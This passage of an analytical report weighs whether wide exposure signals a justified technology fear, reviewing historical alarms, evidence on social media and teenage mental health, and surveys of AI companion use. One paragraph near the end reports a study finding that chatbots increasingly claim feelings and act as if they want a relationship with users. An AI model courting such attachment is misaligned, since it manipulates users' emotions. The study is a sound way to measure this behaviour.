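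| Video games | 97% of US teenagers in 2008 | 73 minutes a day in 2009 | Unclear | Unclear | Serious violence: not confirmed. Harm to players in general: not confirmed. Milder aggression: unresolved. Disorder in a minority: unresolved |
| Cigarettes | Half of US adults by 1950 | 12 a day per adult in 1963 | 50, to half of adults | Other tobacco | Lung cancer: confirmed |
| Leaded petrol | Nearly everyone | Small amounts, every day | 13, to 90% of US petrol | Unleaded petrol | Slow lead poisoning: confirmed |
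| Thalidomide | Under 2% of West Germans | One tablet could be enough | Never reached it | Other sedatives | Birth defects: confirmed |
| Mobile phone radiation | Almost everyone in rich countries | Over 27 minutes of calls a day among the heaviest users | 13, to half of New Zealanders | Landline calls | Brain cancer: not confirmed |

The simplest rule counts exposure as high if at least half of the people in question encountered the technology in ordinary life. By that rule, exposure was high for two of the three confirmed fears, cigarettes and leaded petrol, and for all four of the fears that researchers tested and did not confirm. The likelihood ratio is two-thirds divided by one, or 0.67, so in these cases wide use was slightly more typical of mistaken alarms than of justified ones.

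That figure is unreliable because the cases are hand-picked, there are only seven firm verdicts, and removing thalidomide alone would raise the ratio to exactly 1. It matters more whether any reasonable way of counting produces a useful ratio.

| How the fears are counted | Confirmed fears with high exposure | Unconfirmed fears with high exposure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm verdicts only | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0.67 |
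| Every unresolved fear treated as confirmed | 8 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Every unresolved fear treated as unconfirmed | 2 of 3 | 10 of 11 | 0.73 |
| Unresolved fears sorted to help the test most | 8 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 1.11 |
| Unresolved fears sorted to hurt the test most | 2 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Physical products only | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.67 |
| Media only, treating the fear for clubs and groups as confirmed | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

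The most favourable version assumes that the fears about radio, comics, television and games were correct wherever they are still unresolved, and that only the fear of novels was wrong. Even then the ratio is 1.11, which would raise the chance that an alarm is justified from 20% to about 22%. No fear about the media has been firmly confirmed, so their ratio cannot be calculated without counting a doubtful fear as confirmed.

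Adding the other two measures does not make the test work. If high exposure also requires a technology to reach half of its public within fifteen years, cigarettes no longer qualify and leaded petrol is the only confirmed fear left. Television and mobile phones still qualify among the fears that were not confirmed, and the ratio is again 0.67 if games count as slow to spread. Requiring displaced time as well leaves no confirmed fears, because petrol and pills don't take up people's time. The full three-part test can apply only to things that people spend time on, and those have the fewest firm verdicts.

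The choice of cases could understate how well the test works. People remember panics about popular things, so the list probably omits false alarms about obscure products. Irradiated food, which few people ate, might be one. Adding such cases would improve the result, but it would take seventeen to raise the ratio from 0.67 to 3.5, the level at which high exposure was informative in the earlier invented example.

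The known harms are also a skewed sample. Annenberg Learner, an educational publisher, illustrates harmful substances with tetraethyl lead, asbestos, DDT and PCBs, all widely used. Small disasters like the one at the Welsh nickel refinery are easier to forget, and each one added to the confirmed fears would lower the ratio.

### Signs that did better

Like wide use, a specific, measurable harm is a weak sign that a fear is justified. All three confirmed fears involved such a harm, but so did three of the four unconfirmed ones, because researchers can measure brain tumours, test scores and violent crimes as easily as lung cancers. Being specific makes a fear easier to confirm or refute.

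A demonstrated mechanism separates the cases better. Doctors had long known that lead damages nerves, and in 1953 Wynder and colleagues produced tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar. Elwood and Karipidis note that no established mechanism connects phone radiation with cancer at permitted levels. The unconfirmed fears about television and games had, at most, a plausible story behind them. Still, the lack of a known mechanism should not reassure anyone. Biologists did not identify the protein that thalidomide targets until 2010.

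A dose-response relation worked about as well as a test. Cigarettes and lead both had one, while the unconfirmed fears had no consistent one. In Interphone, the extra risk appeared only among the heaviest callers, and the link between television and test scores changed direction depending on the choice of adjustments. For thalidomide, the day a woman took the drug mattered more than the dose.

The test matches these verdicts partly because researchers used dose-response relations to reach them. Mary Preston also found such a relation for crime dramas, but it was only weak evidence against radio. The relation is convincing when researchers have measured the dose before the harm and dealt with other explanations, as Doll and Hill did. They had these results in the 1950s, while people were still arguing about smoking and well before the US Surgeon General declared in 1964 that it caused lung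 cancer.

Another sign is the source of the warning. Mazur found that warnings were true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference. Henderson at Yale, Doll and Hill in London and Lenz in Hamburg all fit this pattern, whereas the fear of mobile phones spread in 1993 after a widower on American television blamed one for his wife's brain tumour. The source is far from a perfect guide, since Preston's study appeared in a respected medical journal. But a parent could have checked on the first day who was giving the warning and what they had measured, without waiting to see how many people bought the product.

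## Social media: whether more hours bring more harm

University researchers with large data sets are on both sides of the social media debate, so checking who gave the warning doesn't help much. Haidt and Rausch think social media is harming teenagers on a huge scale, and girls most of all. Orben, Odgers and Przybylski have studied much of the same evidence and find it far weaker. Much of the dispute is about whether spending more hours on these platforms makes teenagers worse off.

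### How many hours

Rausch says teenagers were spending four or five hours a day on platforms like Instagram by 2015, which is more than some surveys from the time suggest. The Kaiser Family Foundation found that Americans aged 8 to 18 averaged 22 minutes a day on social networking sites in 2009, counting only computer use. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, put the average for 13- to 18-year-olds at an hour and 11 minutes in 2015 and an hour and 27 minutes in 2021. By these figures, use roughly tripled between 2009 and 2015, but four or five hours a day would describe only heavy users.

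A 2023 Gallup survey came much closer to Rausch's figure. American teenagers reported an average of 4.8 hours a day, with girls at 5.3 and boys at 4.4. Gallup asked about several apps one by one and added up the answers. It also included YouTube, while Common Sense counted online video separately. An hour spent scrolling through Instagram while a YouTube video plays could therefore count twice. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more than 90% of 13- to 18-year-olds in England and Australia use social media, often for over three hours a day.

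People are also bad at estimating their own use. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's estimates with records from their devices and found a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Random errors make any link between hours and depression look weaker than it is, as Haidt points out. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their hours more than happy ones do, the errors could make the link look stronger.

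### How surveys give such different answers

Haidt reports that girls who spend more than four hours a day on social media have two to three times the depression rate of girls who spend an hour or less. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) seems to conflict with this. Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 American and British teenagers in thousands of defensible ways and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The link was about as strong as well-being's link with wearing glasses or eating potatoes.

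Both results can come from the same data. Suppose 500 girls are light users and 500 are heavy users, and 50 of the light users and 100 of the heavy users are depressed. The heavy users have twice the depression rate, but hours explain only 2% of the variation in who is depressed, because 400 heavy users are not depressed and 50 light users are. If 1,000 boys are added, also half light and half heavy users, with 10% depressed in each half, hours explain only about 0.6% of the variation in the whole group, even though the girls' depression rates are the same as before.

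Haidt makes a similar complaint about the 2019 study, that it grouped boys with girls, and social media with television and games. He and the psychologist Jean Twenge reran its code for girls and social media alone and got a correlation of about 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so theirs explains about 4%, ten times the original figure.

Some of the increase came from another change, this one in the control variables. Orben and Przybylski had adjusted for several psychological factors that go with poor mental health, while Haidt and Twenge adjusted only for demographic ones. An unhappy home might drive girls both to Instagram and to depression, in which case leaving it out exaggerates the harm. But if Instagram causes the trouble at home, adjusting for that trouble hides some of the harm. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

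The two sides' estimates are closer than their comparisons suggest. In 2020 Orben reviewed earlier reviews and put the correlation between social media use and lower well-being at 0.10 to 0.15 for both sexes together. Jeff Hancock of Stanford University and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found correlations of 0.12 for depression and 0.13 for anxiety, but no link with a combined measure of well-being. Haidt thinks the two sides nearly agree on a figure above 0.15 for girls, and he compares it to the link between binge drinking and lower well-being rather than the link with eating potatoes. But the size of a correlation doesn't show how much of it is due to reverse causation.

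Studies that follow the same children over time can help with that, but they conflict:

- Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, found that Australian teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day had a higher risk of depressive symptoms a year later. The estimated risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13.
- Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed 11,876 American children from age 9 or 10. Children whose use rose above their own average had more depressive symptoms a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. That is evidence against reverse causation.
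- Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) found effects in both directions among young people in Britain. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls, and lower life satisfaction predicted heavier use.
- Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, aged 11 to 14 at the start, over three school years. Heavier use did not predict later symptoms of anxiety or depression in boys or girls.

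The results for early adolescence give some support to Haidt's idea of a sensitive period, in which social media does lasting damage around puberty and little afterwards. An Australian survey described in The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health* also fits this idea. Children who had started younger had more anxiety and depression, and the age at which they started seemed to matter more than whether they had an account. But parents who let a nine-year-old use TikTok may differ from other parents in ways that also affect their children's mental health. If the sensitive period is real, a teenager's current hours are the wrong measure of exposure.

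### Small effects in large populations

As with violent games, a very small average effect could add up to a lot of harm across millions of teenagers. Suppose that 10% of teenagers score above the cut-off for depression, and that scores follow a bell curve. If social media raised everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, the share above the cut-off would rise to about 11.9%. In a country with ten million teenagers, that would put roughly 190,000 more above the cut-off. A small average could also result from severe harm to a few. An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone is slightly worse off, or that one teenager in twenty is worse off by 1.2 standard deviations and the rest are unharmed.

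By the same arithmetic, a small effect cannot easily explain a very large rise. Rausch told Greenfield that the share of American teenagers reporting a major depressive episode in the past year had increased by more than 150% since 2010. A rise from 8% to 20%, for example, is a 150% increase and would require an average shift of about 0.56 standard deviations.

Haidt cites a calculation by Chris Said that a correlation of 0.17 could account for a 50% increase in the number of depressed girls. That increase would be a serious harm, but it is only a third of the one Rausch describes. The calculation also assumes that the whole correlation is causal. Haidt's main answer is that such correlations do not capture collective harm.

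### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Economists have looked for collective harm from Facebook with the method they had used for television. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college. At first, only people with a college email address could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with about 430,000 responses to a student health survey.

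Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. Students with longer exposure fared worse, and more students said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effect was larger among students who were likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, which suggested that social comparison did more harm than lost time.

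The Facebook rollout is the best evidence Haidt and Rausch have for a collective effect, because nearly everyone at a college got access together. But the students mostly used Facebook on computers, before it had a news feed. Instagram might be worse for a 13-year-old, or teenagers might have learned to cope with it. A shift of 0.085 standard deviations would raise a depression rate of 8% to about 9.3%, so producing most of the rise since 2010 would take a much stronger effect.

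### Experiments in giving it up

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off it for four weeks. From the roughly 1,700 who would accept less than $102, they randomly chose some to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The comparison left out people who wanted more than $102, who may have been the ones who valued Facebook most.

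*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports a second, far larger deactivation experiment, run with Meta, which owns both platforms. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. Some stayed off the platform for six weeks, while the comparison group stayed off for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit of leaving Instagram appeared mainly among women under 25.

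Random assignment rules out reverse causation, but participants knew they had left the platforms, and some may have felt better because they expected to. Both experiments studied adults during election campaigns, when Facebook may be unusually unpleasant. The participants' friends stayed on the platforms, so neither experiment could measure collective harm.

Ferguson (2025) pooled 27 social media experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* and concluded that they did not prove a link. The average effect was 0.088 standard deviations, which Ferguson could not distinguish from zero. Rausch and Haidt replied that the analysis mixed short breaks, which may cause withdrawal, with longer ones, and that people generally felt better in the trials that lasted several weeks. Withdrawal is reasonable to expect, but dividing trials after seeing the results makes it easy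 to find a favourable pattern.

Ferguson's average nearly matches the estimates from the Facebook studies by Braghieri and Allcott, so the two sides disagree less about the likely size of the effect than about whether such a small effect is real and worth worrying about. The large deactivation experiment is persuasive evidence that the effect is real for some adults, but nobody has run a comparable trial on 13-year-olds.

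### Whether it replaced time with friends

Long before Instagram, people worried that going online would leave them with less company. Robert Kraut and colleagues gave 73 households in Pittsburgh computers and internet access and followed 169 people through their first year or two online. In *Internet Paradox* (1998), they reported that heavier internet users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. They called this a paradox because people mostly used the internet to keep in touch with others.

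The average participant spent only about two and a half hours a week online. When Kraut and colleagues went back to 208 of the participants for *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), most of the bad effects had disappeared. A new sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or a television showed generally good effects on social life and well-being, especially for extraverts, but introverts who used the internet more became lonelier. The apparent harm therefore faded as the internet became more common, whereas a simple reading of exposure intensity would predict that it would grow. One explanation is that by then more of people's friends and relatives were online.

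In *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (2022), Jeffrey Hall and Dong Liu reviewed the later research and found little support for the idea that social media lowers well-being by replacing time with friends and family. People who spend longer on social media don't generally see less of their friends. The time often comes from other media or from idle moments, much as television first took time from radio.

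Haidt can point to a different pattern across generations. Jean Twenge, Brian Spitzberg and W. Keith Campbell (2019) found that American teenagers spent less time with friends in person as social media spread, even though the heaviest users saw their friends most. Sociable teenagers may do more of both while teenagers overall go out less. This fits Haidt's empty mall, but it would also happen if stricter parents or fewer places to go had kept teenagers at home and they had turned to their phones for company.

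The 2020 deactivation experiment gives more direct evidence. People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, so Facebook had displaced some of that time. They also spent more time watching television alone.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Removing a whole age group at once would be a good test of Haidt's argument about collective harm, but so far too few children have left for the law to provide one.

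The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the official evaluation, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the time the limit began, and again about three months after it took effect. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem, distress, well-being and time with friends in person did not change.

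This does not show that social media is harmless, because most of the children were still using it. The evaluation also had no comparison group, and its first survey took place near the summer holidays and its second during term. The share of children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" did fall from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer children thought that those without it were missing out. If these changes in perception last, they could help even children who never had an account.

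Barnes and colleagues tested the law by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over. The two groups are much alike, except that the law applies only to the younger one, so a sharp break in use at 16 would probably be due to the law. They followed 408 adolescents and found no clear break. Daily use did fall from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the limit may have had some effect. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%, but might have missed a modest one. The comparison would also miss any benefit that spread to older teenagers when their younger friends left.

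Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found that mental well-being was no better at schools that restricted phones. But the restrictions did little to cut total use, since pupils at those schools spent about as long on their phones over the whole day as pupils elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't show how reducing total use would affect well-being.

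The early results are also relevant to Haidt's claim that a false alarm would do almost no harm. In the official survey, 19.9% of children said the limit had affected them badly, 11.5% said it had affected them well, and 65.4% noticed no effect. Some who felt worse off missed group chats or found it harder to make plans. These harms are mild for most children, but they appeared before the limit had removed most of the accounts.

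### What the juries decided

In March 2026 two American juries ruled against Meta. One, in Los Angeles, found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed or operated their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

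In a case like this, a jury decides a narrower question than the one researchers are asking. A Californian civil jury applies the lower standard of proof that Haidt prefers, and only nine of its twelve members need to agree. The vote was ten to two, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, quoted by MLex. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The jury decided that the companies' conduct had contributed to one woman's illness, which could be true even if social media didn't harm the average user, or false even if it had harmed millions of others.

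The case also concerned the design and operation of the platforms, and no jury had to find that each extra hour adds to the risk. Trials can still produce evidence about cause, because lawyers can obtain internal documents that companies would not give to researchers. Scientists can then test what the documents suggest.

The other verdict depended even less on hours, because a child can meet a predator in the first ten minutes on a platform. A jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to AP (2026). The jury concluded that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. Investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received, CBS News reported.

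Later cases have mostly ended before a jury could decide them. In August, one week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the deal includes a "hard cap" on children's daily time, no push notifications during school hours and limits on features such as "like" counts. Meta has also settled with another teenager during a trial, and has appealed against the Los Angeles verdict. A company may settle for a large sum to avoid the risk of losing, even if it thinks it would win. But if Meta enforces the time cap, researchers may finally be able to study a large and sudden fall in children's hours.

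### What the exposure figures contributed

The speed of adoption provided an argument that studies of individual users could not. Haidt notes that depression and self-harm began to rise among girls in several countries around 2012, just as teenagers were getting smartphones, and says nobody has offered another explanation that fits so many countries.

But the match in timing is weaker than it looks. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie used hospital records from New Jersey to show that part of the apparent rise in the United States came from new advice on screening girls for depression and a change in how hospitals recorded self-harm. Those changes cannot explain why teenagers also reported more distress in anonymous surveys. Ferguson objects that the recent rise in American suicides was not confined to teenagers, which makes a cause specific to them less likely to be the full explanation.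 The lack of a rival explanation is a good reason to take Haidt's seriously, but several smaller causes could have combined differently in each country.

Haidt and Rausch's strongest recent arguments combine direct records of harm with the scale of the platforms. In 2025 they drew on documents from lawsuits to accuse TikTok and Snapchat of harming children "at an industrial scale". Snapchat, for example, had been receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which criminals blackmail people over sexual images. The platform's size helps explain the high total, but the evidence of harm is the reports. A sceptic could accept all the reports and still argue that they justify better protection from blackmailers rather than a limit on hours.

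In a chapter for the World Happiness Report in 2026, Haidt and Rausch claimed more broadly that social media harms enough adolescents to change the figures for whole populations. The same report's warning about policies built on overstated evidence is a fair objection to the certainty of that claim, but it does not rule out that the claim is true. The evidence indicates that Facebook, and probably Instagram, harms adults slightly on average. The evidence of harm to young teenagers, especially girls, is suggestive, but whether social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression remains unresolved.

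The exposure figures gave researchers good reasons to study the question, and Haidt's ideas about displacement led them to compare whole communities. They learned what they know about harm from those comparisons and from experiments. Even a firm verdict on social media would change the test's likelihood ratio only slightly, if at all. Adding social media to the confirmed fears in the earlier count would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.75, and adding it to the unconfirmed ones would leave the ratio at 0.67.

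## Surveys and usage records: how many people use AI companions, how much and how fast

When Haidt and Cowen argued about artificial friends in 2024, they had little idea how many people would want one. Survey estimates of AI companion use since then range from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys count. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies, such as Character.AI and Replika, built their products for this. People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly for information, writing and work, but someone can use the same account for help with an essay or a break-up.

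### How many people use chatbots at all

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots. *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 24% used them daily, including 4% who used them almost constantly. *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports daily use among 31% of adults aged 18 to 29, 34% of those aged 30 to 49 and 7% of those aged 65 and over.

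McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots in autumn 2025, and about three in ten did so daily. Only about half of parents said their teenager used them, so surveys of parents probably underestimate teenagers' use.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives a higher figure, 86% of children aged 9 to 17, but that includes the AI summaries above search results, which a child can read without choosing to use AI. A smaller share, 67%, had used a chatbot. In Britain, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of adults use AI tools such as ChatGPT, while 89% of online adults use social media.

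### Why counts of companion users disagree

The 72% figure comes from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, described in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), this definition covered ChatGPT and Claude as well as apps like Character.AI, because teenagers also use general-purpose chatbots for company.

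Pew's survey gives good reason to doubt that every teenager kept to this definition. A few months later, only 64% of the same age group had used a chatbot of any kind. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the share who have tried one cannot be larger than that. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that some teenagers may have confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought a lot of children were probably using companions anyway.

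The choice of participants cannot explain the whole gap. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) notes that 719 of the teenagers came from a randomly recruited panel and 341 from a panel without random recruitment, which may attract keener users of technology. But even if all 341 said they had tried a companion, about 59% of the others must have said the same for the total to reach 72%. This estimate ignores the adjustments that pollsters make for age and other factors.

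Trying a companion is also very different from using one often. In the same survey, 13% of teenagers used companions daily and another 21% a few times a week, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. About a third had used them for social purposes, including role-play and conversation practice. Pew asked about narrower purposes and found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

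The figures for adults vary in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who use them to search for information. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on an Elon University poll, classes 27% of online American adults as "AI companion users". This group includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months, as 66% of its members had. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all online adults.

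Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults about their use of AI before a trial. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample resembled the British census population, but participants had agreed to join a month-long study of AI, so they may have been more interested in it than most people. Ofcom found that 12% of AI users, or about 6% of all British adults, used it for "conversational purposes". Its question may have missed some people whom Kirk's survey would count, such as someone who once asked ChatGPT for comfort after a funeral and didn't think of that as conversation.

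| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share of those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
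| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | The same, daily | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Online American adults | Any of seven personal uses, including amusement, in the past six months | 27% |
| Ofcom | British adults | Conversational purposes | About 6% |
| Pew Research Center | American adults | Companionship | 4% |

The best figure to use depends on the feared harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in a crisis, a single conversation could be enough to cause harm, so it matters how many people have ever confided in one. If the fear is that people will gradually lose the habit of seeing friends, daily use is a better guide. On the narrower measures, roughly one adult in twenty uses AI companions, and even 4% of American adults is more than ten million people.

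### How much time they spend

A daily chatbot user might ask one question about a recipe or spend three hours in a role-play. Usage records can show the difference, but the best ones cover general-purpose chatbots rather than AI companions.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from the home computers of American households. ChatGPT's share of browsing time rose from 0.14% in late 2023 to 0.40% in late 2024. If every household browsed for two hours a day, 0.40% would be an average of 29 seconds per household. Only 16.3% of households had ever used ChatGPT on those computers by late 2024, so those households would average about three minutes a day.

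Three minutes is a low estimate for ChatGPT, because the records leave out phones and work computers and people have probably increased their use since 2024. The missing phone use matters most for companionship, since 60% of the companion users in the Elon poll mainly used chatbots on a phone, so the figure can't be used to estimate the time people spend with companions.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used software to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. They found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% games and role-play. In July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The average user therefore sent about one message on relationships or personal reflection every two weeks.

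Few users probably send the average number of personal messages. If 5% of users wrote all of them, each would send about ten a week. The researchers also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, the group that worries Haidt most. Their figure is good evidence that ChatGPT is not mainly used as a companion, but it doesn't measure how many people use it as one.

The usual figures for companion apps come from the companies that make them. Character.AI has said that its users average more than an hour a day, which would put it closer to social media than to ChatGPT in time spent per user. Companies have a commercial reason to publicise long sessions, and such averages usually leave out people who quit after trying the app. Even if the figure is right, total use across the population remains small. If 2% of adults spent an hour a day on companion apps, the average across all adults would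 be 72 seconds a day.

### How fast they spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI of some kind.

Those totals are worldwide, so a national figure is better for comparing AI with earlier technologies. Pew Research Center's surveys found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, 23% by February 2024 and 34% by 2025, and that 44% used it in February 2026. Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows use of any chatbot rising from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in 2026. Pew changed its wording between those years, so the exact increase is uncertain. Still, chatbots reached about half of American adults a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, while radio took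 about eleven years to reach half of American homes.

Part of that difference comes from what people had to do to count as users. A family had to buy or build a radio, while most people could open ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. Chatbots have not reached mass adoption if that means half of adults using one every day.

Social media is a closer comparison. Common Sense Media cites Pew's finding that 73% of online American teenagers used social networking sites by 2009. That was six years after Myspace launched and five years after Facebook started at Harvard, though Common Sense Media puts the Facebook gap at about three years. Seven in ten teenagers had used some form of generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Common Sense Media warns that these surveys used different definitions and age groups, but AI probably spread at least as fast.

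Companion apps did not spread as fast as ChatGPT. Replika dates from 2017, and Character.AI opened to the public in 2022, a couple of months before ChatGPT. In the Elon poll, 8% of companion users, or about 2% of online adults, had used Character.AI in the past six months.

Companionship could spread much faster through the general-purpose chatbots people already use than through dedicated companion products. In Kirk's survey, 68% used general-purpose AI and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored how strongly each behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, for instance by claiming feelings or experiences. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. With an update, a company could make its chatbot more affectionate towards hundreds of millions of people who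 had not chosen to install a companion.

### What people stopped doing

Blank and colleagues also studied what ChatGPT displaced. People who take up ChatGPT may be changing their habits for other reasons. Someone who loses a job, for example, might start using it for cover letters and spend more time on recruitment sites. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites ChatGPT could partly replace, such as Wikipedia, were more likely to adopt it later. The researchers then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households that had spent more or less time on these sites in 2021, adjusting for age, income and city.

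By one estimate, adopting ChatGPT cut search engines' share of browsing time by about 18 percentage points and news sites' share by 4, while games' share rose by 10. The shares for social media and communication sites did not change significantly. Early television had also mostly displaced similar media.

The direction of these changes is more believable than their size. The same method gives an estimate that ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5, an enormous effect for a website that took up so little of people's time. The margin of error runs from a rise of about 10% to an eighteen-fold increase. As with the television studies, other changes could distort the result. For example, many of the households using study sites in 2021 might have had teenagers who had left school by 2024 and had more time for games. The two kinds of household had similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's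 release, which makes such a distortion less likely but does not rule it out.

None of these data directly measure whether AI companions displace time with other people. Records from a home computer can't show whether its owner skipped a visit to a friend, and people may talk to companions on their phones late at night, when they would otherwise have been asleep or watching television.

Pew's respondents most often said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships. In the Elon poll, 59% of companion users preferred talking with friends and family, 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both about equally. But about a third of the teenage companion users in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey had chosen to discuss something important with AI instead of a person. Some conversations have moved from people to chatbots, though nobody knows whether these teenagers spend less time with people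 overall. A teenager who rehearses a difficult talk with a chatbot might also be more willing to have it with a parent.

### Whether worry rose with awareness

If rapid spread is enough to cause a panic, ChatGPT's first year should have caused one. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the Netherlands by surveying a panel of adults four times between January and October 2023 and using software to measure the tone of 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT.

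The share of the panel who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%, though asking them about it repeatedly may have contributed to the rise. People who followed news outlets that covered ChatGPT more heavily tended to hear of it sooner. Average opinion barely changed, going from 3.58 to 3.59 on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better). The share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in news coverage fell.

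The apparent lack of a panic over ChatGPT counts against the idea that a new technology causes alarm as soon as everyone hears about it. It is a weaker test of Orben's account, in which worry grows as a technology takes up more of children's time. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet* (2024), an early Dutch survey, found that only one adult in ten had used ChatGPT, and that people on average already expected its effect on society to be large and negative. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that journalists and politicians may have learned to react more calmly, or that ChatGPT seemed to threaten skilled workers more than children. They also accept that a panic may not have started yet.

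American opinion in 2026 gives some support to that last possibility. About two-thirds of the adults in Pew's survey thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 40% expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, far more than expected it to do good. These answers concern AI as a whole, including its effects on privacy, so they don't measure alarm about companions specifically. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older people, even though they were more likely to use AI.

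### Separate scores for chatbots and companions

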